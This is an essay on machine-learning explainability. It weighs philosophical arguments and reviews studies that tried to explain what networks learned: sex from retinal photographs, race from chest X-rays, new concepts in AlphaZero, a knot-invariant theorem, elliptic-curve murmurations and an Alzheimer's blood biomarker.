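A clear description of a model can leave such faults in place because, as Selbst and Barocas observed, people tend to judge a described rule by intuition. If a lender reveals that its model refuses applicants from district A, people may accept the rule because they can think of a plausible but possibly false explanation, such as that the district is poor and its residents struggle to repay.

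Evidence that the story is true would explain why the rule works, but the two analysts of the lending rules had such evidence and still disagreed. The developers' records, which Selbst and Barocas recommend consulting, may help more. In the health case, a record of why the developers chose to predict cost would have been more useful than a list of the algorithm's weights. But such a record doesn't show that the developers' reasons were good, so someone still has to judge them.

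In a simpler example from *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh 2021), a hiring algorithm rejects Nora's job application because she is a woman. Kasirzadeh argues that this explanation isn't a good one, even if it is true and Nora understands it, because gender shouldn't have counted.

This seems to confuse a bad explanation with a bad reason for the decision. Nora needs this explanation to challenge her rejection, and a false but more acceptable one would be worse for her. The example does support Selbst and Barocas, however, since the explanation could be complete without justifying the decision.

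### Whether values affect the truth of an explanation

The opposing view is that values help people choose among true explanations but have no bearing on whether the explanations are true. Hitchcock and Knobe quote several philosophers who hold something like this about causes. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to single out one of them. David Lewis acknowledged that people do this but said he had nothing to say about the principles behind it. Hitchcock and Knobe agree that all the conditions have equal standing in the causal structure, but they think the ordinary concept of a cause would be of little use if it applied equally to all of them.

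The experiments on norms show how people talk about causes. Concluding that causation itself depends on norms is a further step. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, examines two defenses of that step and argues that in each case an account without norms has more support.

Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, describes a case in which Samantha's genes lead to illiteracy, but only under a certain background condition. One such condition would be a society that bars girls from school. Being female would then predict illiteracy very well, and a model would learn this. People who consider the ban wrong will think about what would happen without it and deny that Samantha's genes are the real cause. Knobe argues that this depends on their values, not just on how likely they think the condition is.

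A defender of the opposing view can accept all of this. In such a society, Samantha would have learned to read if she had been born a boy, and she would also have learned if the ban hadn't existed. Critics and supporters of the ban can agree on both statements, but they disagree about which one deserves attention.

The view is harder to apply when the variables involve values, as with race in the police records or need in health care. Even then, once people settle on a definition, the facts determine whether an explanation that uses it is true. The opposing view therefore seems right about truth, and it counts against the strong thesis that nobody can explain a pattern without value knowledge. Investigators can find true explanations of a model by inspecting it, whatever their values. But without value knowledge, they couldn't tell which explanation answers a patient's or an applicant's question,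 or whether the pattern is a good reason to act.

### Whether plausible reasons are worth the lost accuracy

Some sceptics think people should care less about whether a model's reasons seem sensible. In one thought experiment, a model detects cancerous cells in microscope images. It could rely on protein cluster A, which identifies them with an AUC of 0.99, or on cluster B, with an AUC of 0.989. The two almost always appear together in cancerous cells. Cluster B looks dark and ugly, as people expect cancer to look, while even an expert would think cluster A was harmless.

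Doctors might more readily accept a model that relies on B. But if they chose it for that reason, it would misrank about one more in every thousand pairs of one cancerous and one healthy cell. The sceptic argues that if accepting this small loss of accuracy seems foolish, we should worry even more about the time and computing power that researchers spend on making models explainable. They could have used those resources to improve accuracy, and nobody knows how much accuracy has been lost.

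One reply is that the model relying on A is already explainable, because researchers can show which cluster it uses and how well that cluster predicts cancer. On this view, people who reject the explanation just dislike how A looks. This is a good reply, and it distinguishes being able to explain a model from finding the explanation natural.

Another reply is that requiring an explanation might make models more accurate on new cases, by making them less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. The sceptic can accept that this sometimes happens but doubt that it usually does. Neither side offers measurements, so the exchange doesn't settle how often explainability reduces accuracy.

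The thought experiment also assumes that A is the better sign of cancer, which people are often unsure about in practice. The metal token in the X-rays would also have improved a network's score on images from the same hospitals. An unfamiliar pattern is therefore a good reason to run another test, such as one on cells prepared by a different laboratory. If cluster A still did better, doctors would have good grounds to rely on it even if nobody could explain why it indicates cancer.

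## Patterns in medical images that machines found before doctors did

The pneumonia doctors could suggest a cause for the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. But eye doctors knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas when neural networks learned to tell them apart in photographs. Several groups have since tried to work out what the networks found.

### Predicting sex from the retina

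In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks to predict several risk factors for heart disease, including sex, from photographs of the back of the eye, which are quick and cheap to take. The training photographs came from 284,335 patients. The researchers tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from an American eye-screening service. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups. Both groups came from the same sources as the training data, so this result alone can't rule out that the networks relied on a quirk in how those sources collected their images.

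Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, a kind of heat map, to find out where the information was. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each risk factor without knowing which factor a map was for. They agreed that the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. They also found nonspecific highlighting in half of the maps.

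Like other heat maps, these showed locations but not which property of the disc or the vessels mattered. The maps also came from smaller, less powerful networks than the ones that reached 0.97, and the two sets of networks may have used different features.

### AUC and accuracy

Later studies report their results in different ways, which makes them easy to misread. For a network that scores how likely someone is to be female, AUC is the share of woman–man pairs in which the woman scores higher. Suppose three women score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three men score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9 (about 0.89). Accuracy is the share of people the network classifies correctly, and it depends on the score above which the network calls someone female. With a cutoff of 0.5, the network gets four of the six right (67%). With a cutoff of 0.35, it gets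 five right (83%), but the AUC is still 0.89.

There is a rough way to convert one measure into the other. Assume that there are equally many men and women, and that their scores follow two bell curves of the same width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)
best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, and an AUC of 0.93 to about 85%.

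The second conversion closely resembles a real case. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) had clinicians build a network with Google software that requires no programming. On new UK Biobank photographs, the network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera and treated many people with eye disease. Accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was 85.4% for eyes without disease at the fovea, the small area responsible for the sharpest vision, and 69.4% for eyes with it. The higher accuracy in eyes without foveal disease is evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on UK Biobank's camera. Korot and colleagues took the lower accuracy in eyes with foveal disease as a sign that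 the network uses the fovea, though those eyes may also differ elsewhere.

Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, concluded that the optic disc was the main source of the information their network used to predict sex. The network, trained and tested on retinal photographs of people in Singapore, had an AUC of 0.87 for single photographs, but only 0.69 for 649 photographs that didn't include the disc. Those photographs showed the outer parts of the retina, so they lacked more than the disc, and 0.69 is still well above chance. Betzler and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rank the disc's importance against the fovea's. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show which property of the disc or the fovea differs between the sexes.

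### Fourteen hypotheses from one network

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, made the most systematic attempt to identify such properties. They used pictures of a network's workings as a source of ideas, not as explanations, and then tested those ideas on new photographs.

The researchers developed their network on 4,746 images, leaving out eyes with visible disease so that it couldn't infer sex from illnesses more common in men or women. They also flipped every image of a right eye to look like a left one. The network was much weaker than Google's, with an AUC of 0.66 on test images from one source and 0.73 on those from the other. A copy trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance.

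The researchers then examined heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. They also used a procedure that alters a photograph so that the network classifies it more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc that stood out more from its surroundings, while in the "female" versions the disc faded.

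From these pictures they formed two general ideas, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc. They turned these into 14 hypotheses about measurable quantities, such as the area of the disc, the brightness of the ring around it and the number of vessel branches.

They reported that in 100 new images, nine of the 14 measurements differed between the sexes in the expected direction. The paper is inconsistent about which nine, because its results list ten statistically significant differences, and one of these, the area covered by vessels near the fovea, is missing from the retest. They then measured nine quantities in another 400 images, and five differences were still statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

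| Feature of male eyes | Effect size in 100 images | Effect size in 400 images |
|---|---|---|
| More junctions between vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quadrant nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

An effect size here is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, like d in the formulas above. All five effects were smaller in the larger sample, as expected when researchers start by selecting the differences that look largest in a small sample. The largest remaining effect, 0.30, corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.58. The five findings also overlap, since vessels with more branches usually have more junctions and a greater total length.

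Delavari and colleagues tested whether people could learn to see the differences. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to pick the man's. They chose correctly 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. After roughly 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists reached 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of such photographs improved just as much.

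AUC measures how often the right member of a pair is picked, so 65.9% can fairly be compared with the network's 0.66 and 0.73. However, the training combined descriptions of the features with 50 practice pairs and feedback on each one. No group practised without the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from cues that people found themselves.

The researchers brought a lot of knowledge to this work. They knew which marks in the photographs were vessels and where the disc and the fovea were. They knew to divide lengths by the distance between disc and fovea, because cameras differ in how much of the eye they show. They had to choose quantities that someone could measure, and they needed 500 photographs that had not been used to build the network. None of this was knowledge of how men's and women's retinas differ in photographs. The study therefore counts against the strong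 thesis, at least if "prior" knowledge means knowing the particular pattern in advance.

### Whether the network relies on the five features

The five differences exist in real eyes, but the network may not use any of them. Delavari and colleagues didn't edit the vessels in a photograph to see whether the network's output changed. The network might rely on vessel thickness, which the altered photographs suggested but which wasn't among the 14 measurements. The altered photographs also suggested that men have brighter discs with sharper edges, but the researchers found no such difference in real eyes.

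The researchers argue that the trained observers' scores are consistent with people having learned everything the team had drawn from the network. But equal scores are weak evidence of this, because two observers can be right equally often while using different cues. The released data include the network's outputs and the measurements for each eye, so a better test would be to check whether, among men only, eyes with more branches get more "male" scores. If they don't, that would be a good reason to doubt that the network uses branches, though a positive result would not prove that it does.

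Even a complete account of this network would not explain the original result. A network with an AUC of 0.73 may use only a small part of the information that one with an AUC of 0.97 uses.

### Starting from clinical measurements

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), a Japanese group, started instead with measurements that eye doctors already used. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* describes 42 of them: the angles of the main arteries and veins, the position of the fovea relative to the disc, how oval the disc is, and the colour of the retina at nine places. For each place, the group recorded the average red, green and blue values and the share of red, R/(R + G + B). They then used a form of logistic regression to predict sex from all 42 measurements.

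The group reports an accuracy of 77.9% for people in their twenties, 63.2% for children of about eight and a half, and 80.4% for people over 40. Women's discs were more oval, their vessels were closer to the fovea, and the colour around the disc was greener. People chose every input to this model, so it is easy to see what it uses. But Delavari and colleagues object that the first of these studies compared about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for the number of comparisons. They also object that nobody knows whether neural networks use the same features.

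It is also unclear whether the percentages are accuracies or AUCs. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) and Korot and colleagues both treat the 77.9% as an AUC. The Japanese group calls it accuracy, but it used AUC to evaluate accuracy in its study of the over-40s, so the 80.4% may be an AUC too. The group has also mistakenly described Google's AUC of 0.97 as 97% accuracy. By the rough conversion above, the accuracy would be closer to 91%.

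Dieck and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to the Japanese group's first study. They trained a network on UK Biobank photographs that classified the sex of 82.9% of people correctly, then tested several ideas about how it did so. One idea was that the network detected a patchy pattern in women's retinas, which might arise because women usually have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one off at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and wouldn't have this pattern, so a network that relied on it should have classified them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

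Dieck and colleagues also covered parts of photographs with grey squares to see when the network's score changed. The area around the optic disc mattered in 80% of 120 photographs, and the area around the fovea, at the centre of the macula, mattered in about half. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they noticed the angle between the vessels leaving the disc and found that it correlated with sex. The Japanese group had also arrived at vessel angles, but already knew of research suggesting that women's eyes have a different shape. Dieck and colleagues conclude that a network can show people where to look without domain expertise. That is a fair conclusion, but people still had to be able to recognise the vessels to see what was there.

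Unlike the other group, Dieck and colleagues found no difference in colour between the sexes. They suspect this is because their image preparation increased contrast and evened out the colours. Their network also gave noticeably different predictions for raw and prepared photographs. Two networks trained on images of the same eyes could therefore learn different patterns, depending on how the images were prepared.

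In their online quiz, participants classified single photographs with an average accuracy of 54% after a tutorial and 50 practice images, a less encouraging result than in the training experiment. The ophthalmologists scored 65.9% on the easier task of choosing between two photographs, equivalent to about 61% on single photographs by the rough conversion. That is still better than 54% but far below the network's 82.9%. Dieck and colleagues infer that the network uses additional features that nobody has identified and perhaps nobody can imagine.

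### Why men's and women's retinas differ

None of these experiments explains why the sexes differ. The Japanese group has looked for clues in data from the island of Kumejima, where it measured the healthy right eyes of 838 men and 815 women aged 40 or older. Its model gives each eye a "fundus sex index" from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). The index averaged 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women.

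In the 2024 study, taller people had more masculine retinas, with a correlation of −0.40 between height and the index, but the correlation was 0.01 among men and −0.04 among women. Height has little to do with the retina, and the overall correlation arises because men are taller and also have lower scores. Within each sex, eyeball length correlated slightly more strongly with the index, at −0.12 among men and −0.13 among women. But when Yamashita and colleagues took the individual measurements into account, this link disappeared in men.

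Eye length also can't explain one of the main differences, that the vessels lie closer to the fovea in women. According to the group's earlier research, the vessels lie closer to the fovea in longer eyes. Men have longer eyes on average, so length alone would put the vessels closer in men.

Another idea is that sex hormones shape the retina. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, followed 109 schoolchildren from age eight and a half to eleven and a half. The model's accuracy in judging sex rose from 56.3% to 73.1%. This fits the idea that differences appear around puberty, though the researchers did not measure the children's hormones.

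Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) returned to Kumejima in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. Smokers had more masculine retinas than non-smokers, but only because most of the smokers were men; the difference disappeared within each sex. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine retinas than other women. The researchers had expected the opposite, since female hormones are thought to protect against both conditions. They then divided the women at age 50, found the association only in the older group, and suggested that women with high hormone levels might have been protected until menopause.

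The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is speculative. Only 27 of the women had diabetes, and when the researchers analysed sex, age, smoking and both diseases together, only sex was significantly related to the index. After nearly a decade of research, scientists have confirmed some differences between men's and women's retinas but have not established a cause.

### Predicting race from X-rays

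In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from such images.

Gichoya and colleagues listed possible explanations and tested them one by one. For some, they checked how well the suspected cue alone predicted race. For others, they removed the cue or held it fixed and ran a network on the images.

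| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Use it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Use them alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Use the diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Disease | Train on groups with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and build | Use them all together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

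Most of these results show that a network must use more than the suspected cue. They don't rule out that it also uses that cue, or that a combination of cues, including unrecorded ones, explains its success. Another weakness of the bone test is that the researchers couldn't check whether some bone remained in the images.

The result of 0.75 is the hardest to interpret. Equalising the rates of disease may have removed something the network used, or may have left it with fewer images to train on. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about the claim in the paper's abstract that the networks' success isn't due to proxies for race. The discussion section has a more cautious version, in which several features together could be partly responsible.

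Searching for where in the image the information lay was no more successful, and heat maps were of little use, because it was nearly everywhere. Networks could usually predict race from one ninth of an image almost as well as from the whole. They also did well on scans filtered to leave only fine texture, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

### How the images were taken

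If the information about race came partly from how technicians took and processed the picture, we would expect it to be spread over the whole image. For example, a hospital might X-ray Black patients in bed with a portable machine more often than other patients, and every part of those images could then look slightly different for reasons unrelated to the patients' bodies. Gichoya and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely because networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still predicted race well. But technicians can use different settings on the same machine.

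Later research supports the suspicion. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a model identified race from pixel intensity counts, which record how many pixels have each level of brightness but contain no shapes. It also cites a 2024 study in *Nature Communications* which found that the settings used to take X-rays influence how networks recognise race. Correcting for these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of some models to classify sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others.

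*RadDiff* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion, that a network's success at identifying race from chest X-rays came largely from non-biological differences. It trained the network on 15,000 X-rays and selected images of White and Asian patients whose race the network predicted with more than 95% confidence. It then drew its conclusion from the output of a system that describes differences between sets of images in words. These descriptions are useful evidence about the images, but the network doesn't necessarily use the differences they describe.

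Experiments that remove part of the image are more informative about the network. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that a network could still predict race accurately from MRI scans of the heart after the heart was removed, but not from images cropped tightly around it. The information was mostly elsewhere in the images, and came partly from the body, such as the fat under the skin, and partly from the scanning, such as flaws in the image.

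Ultrasound gave a different result again. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions didn't work well at the other institution. The researchers think the networks were predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in their data. An explanation that holds for one kind of scan may therefore not hold for another.

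Nobody has yet shown how much of the success in predicting race from chest X-rays comes from image settings and how much from patients' bodies. It is also uncertain whether networks trained to detect disease use race. Gichoya and colleagues didn't test this, though they say the networks appear to. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* describes networks trained to measure breast density, which researchers then adapted to predict race with an AUC of about 0.8. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the networks used information about race to measure density.

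A full list of the visual cues would still not explain why those cues are associated with race. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. If portable machines turned out to be an important cue, researchers would still have to find out why hospitals used them more often for some patients, and whether those patients arrived sicker or received worse care.

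## New knowledge drawn from models in chess, mathematics and blood tests

Researchers have only partly explained the patterns that networks found in retinas and X-rays. They have got further by examining models in chess, mathematics and one study of blood samples. These cases are the best evidence so far that examining a model can produce knowledge nobody had before.

### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar ideas

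DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues showed that it still came to represent many human chess concepts, which they could predict from the network's activations.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers might use ideas that people lack, or they might store familiar ideas in a form that the tests missed.

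In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They started from AlphaZero's choices because they couldn't start from a list of named concepts. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves and replies, then follows the most promising one. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen sequence with worse ones from the same search and looked for what distinguished them inside the network.

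Each position in a sequence produces a list of activations z at a given layer. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

minimise ‖v‖₁
subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ comes from step t of the chosen sequence and zₜ⁻ from step t of a worse one. Making the sum of absolute values small favours a v with few nonzero entries, as it does in a sparse autoencoder. (A v made up entirely of zeros would satisfy these conditions trivially, so the inequality has to hold by some margin.)

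Suppose a layer has three units. Its activations after the first and second moves are (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1) in the chosen sequence, and (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1) in a worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 2 and 3 for the chosen sequence and 1 and 1 for the worse one, so the first unit alone separates them. A real layer has thousands of units. The researchers compared the chosen sequence with several worse ones that branched off at different points, so that fewer weights would fit by accident. For plans that work by preventing something, they required the chosen sequence to score lower instead of higher.

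This procedure uses no chess terms, such as fork or pin, but it assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations and that one concept is enough to motivate a plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that don't fit these assumptions.

To choose which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and positions from grandmasters' games covered 7,857. In another, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. They searched these two layers using positions where a weaker and a stronger version of AlphaZero chose different moves. An idea that only the stronger version used was more likely to be advanced.

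### Keeping the concepts that are useful and new

Most of the directions were of little interest. Some represented known ideas, and others applied to only one position.

To find the useful concepts, Schut and colleagues tested whether each one could improve an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected positions in which the concept separated the chosen sequence of moves from a worse one, and picked a version whose first choice matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this version to copy the finished network's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

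For the reported concepts, students learned much faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on the random positions, so some of what they learned must have been useful in chess generally, not only where the concept applied.

To find the new ones, the researchers tried to rebuild each v from the main directions in human games, then from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors:

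novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢwᵢ‖²

Each u is a direction from human games, each w is a direction from AlphaZero's games, and both sums use the same number of directions. The second filter kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions. It removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both.

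The novelty score is a reasonable proxy, but it measures what appears in a sample of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to play. Schut and colleagues chose the measure because they thought judging novelty by description would be too subjective, especially since describing a new idea in ordinary language makes it sound like an old one.

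### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's sequences of moves, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

The players received only example puzzles. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or gave them a written explanation of the concept, and the method doesn't produce such explanations.

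| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The paper reports the last player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than the printed 7 out of 15. With either denominator, the group improved from 25% correct to about 46% or 47%.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 if eight gains and two losses add up to 11 puzzles over 13 concepts. The average gain would still be more than twice 0.32, so the players probably did improve somewhat.

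It's harder to say what the players learned. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions might simply have encouraged them to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. They could have checked by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the computer students, but the human experiment, which they call a proof of concept, had no such comparison.

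One of the puzzles gives an example of a new idea in chess. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero's solution was to move it two squares further, where it attacks a knight, and then retreat to the grandmaster's square after Black drives it away with a pawn. White seems to have wasted a move, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defence around Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. This sacrifice leaves White with the better position, but it would lose if Black's pawn were still on its old square.

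Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them here for a long-term advantage was new. In another puzzle that the method assigned to the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of White's pieces, but they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two have in common. They also compared the concept's direction with those of named concepts and found it was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

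The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Examples from inside the network seem to have taught a player something that the researchers couldn't fully put into words. This supports inspection, though more as a way to pass on a skill than to explain one. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they expected that only experts could learn from such examples, so the teaching also relied on what the students already knew.

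### From a network to a theorem about knots

The mathematicians who used a network to study knots arrived at a statement they could prove. A knot in mathematics is a closed loop in space. Two loops are the same knot if someone can move one into the shape of the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating invariants, which are quantities that such movements don't change.

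Some invariants come from geometry. For most of the knots in this work, the space around the knot has one natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, so its volume and certain lengths within it depend only on the knot. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) reports that mathematicians and DeepMind researchers suspected the two kinds were related in some way nobody had noticed.

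They first trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. The philosopher Eamon Duede reports in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that the network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. This was good evidence that a relationship existed but did not show what the relationship was.

The next step was to score the inputs. For each geometric invariant xᵢ, the researchers calculated

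rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over the training examples

where L is the network's loss. A high score means that small changes in that invariant make a large difference to the error. Three numbers stood out, all of them describing the surface of a tube around the knot. If one cuts this surface open and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around the tube. The three numbers were the length of λ and the two coordinates of μ. A second network that received only these three was almost as accurate as the first.

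The signature depended on the three numbers in a complicated way, and the scores gave no formula. By studying plots of the data, the mathematicians found that a single new quantity, which they named the natural slope, made the relationship simple:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²

Here λ is a positive real number, μ is a complex number, and Re denotes the real part. The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle and moves further from zero as the parallelogram leans over. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. For a knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i, the slope is about −18.6, and twice the signature is −16.

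Davies and colleagues then conjectured that the gap between the two is never much larger than the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂

where σ is the signature, and c₁ and c₂ are the same for every knot. Several large collections of knots supported the conjecture, but it was false.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), a proof paper by some of the same researchers, gives counterexamples to the conjecture. They are made by taking three strands of a suitable knot that run in the same direction and twisting them around each other. Once there are many twists, each additional full twist lowers the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8, so after 1,000 twists the gap between them is about 1,000. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ works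 for all these knots.

The researchers repaired the statement with another invariant that had scored highly, the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest point. They proved that

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³

for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot. Heavy twisting makes the injectivity radius very small and inj⁻³ very large, which leaves room for the growing gap. The most extreme knot they found requires c to be at least 0.234, and they think 0.3 might be enough. They also proved a second version that does without the injectivity radius and instead corrects the slope for certain short loops in the space.

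The proof constructs a surface with the knot as its edge, limits how complicated this surface can be, and applies an existing theorem about calculating signatures from surfaces. It doesn't mention the network. The mathematicians suspected that a relationship existed, chose which invariants to try, defined the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. They didn't need to know the relationship in advance, so the case counts against the strong thesis just as the new measurements of the retina do. The case is weaker support for inspecting a network's internals, because all the attribution scores were for inputs that already had names. Nobody worked out what the hidden units computed, and the network may well have used a different formula.

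The same group used this method in another branch of mathematics, on a problem about symmetry that had been open for 40 years. They proposed a formula and found no exceptions in about three million cases, but at the time they had not proved it. The knot conjecture had also passed large tests before the twisted knots turned out to be counterexamples.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

Machine classification also drew attention to a pattern in number theory. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Mathematicians often count the equation's solutions on a clock with p hours, where p is prime. This equation has seven solutions on a five-hour clock, and the difference, 5 − 7 = −2, is called a₅. Each curve also has a rank, which reflects how plentiful its solutions in ordinary fractions are. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many.

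Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that standard classifiers could often predict a curve's rank from a list of its aₚ values. With Alexey Pozdnyakov, they then averaged aₚ over many curves of the same rank and similar complexity, and plotted the average against p. In 2022 they reported that the averages rise and fall in waves, which they called murmurations after the shapes that flocks of starlings make.

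Mathematicians already expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions on these clocks, so they expected some difference between the averages, but the waves surprised them. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved that a version of the pattern holds for modular forms, which are closely related to elliptic curves. The classifiers' success was a reason to look at the numbers, but the waves are visible in simple averages that anyone could have plotted without a classifier.

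### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, claims to have found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers in a study with Prima Mente, the company behind a model called Pleiades. The claim comes from Goodfire's own account of the study, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), which is not an independent assessment.

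Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. Pleiades is a seven-billion-parameter model trained on such fragments and on DNA from cells, along with data on methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active. Prima Mente used the model's representations to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The independent test set was 25 people from another group, OPTIMA, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

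Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on it. Probes showed that the model's last layer contained information about methylation and the length of each fragment, but they did not show whether the classifier used either. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and used gradients to score how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

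The company also examined how the model arranges fragments of different lengths. Plotted in three dimensions, they form a U-shaped curve, and Goodfire thinks its bends mark biologically meaningful lengths. One of these is 167 base pairs, roughly the length of DNA wound around one of the protein spools that package it in a cell, plus the stretch linking it to the next spool. This is suggestive, but the account describes the curvature as lowest near 167 in one passage and as peaking there in another.

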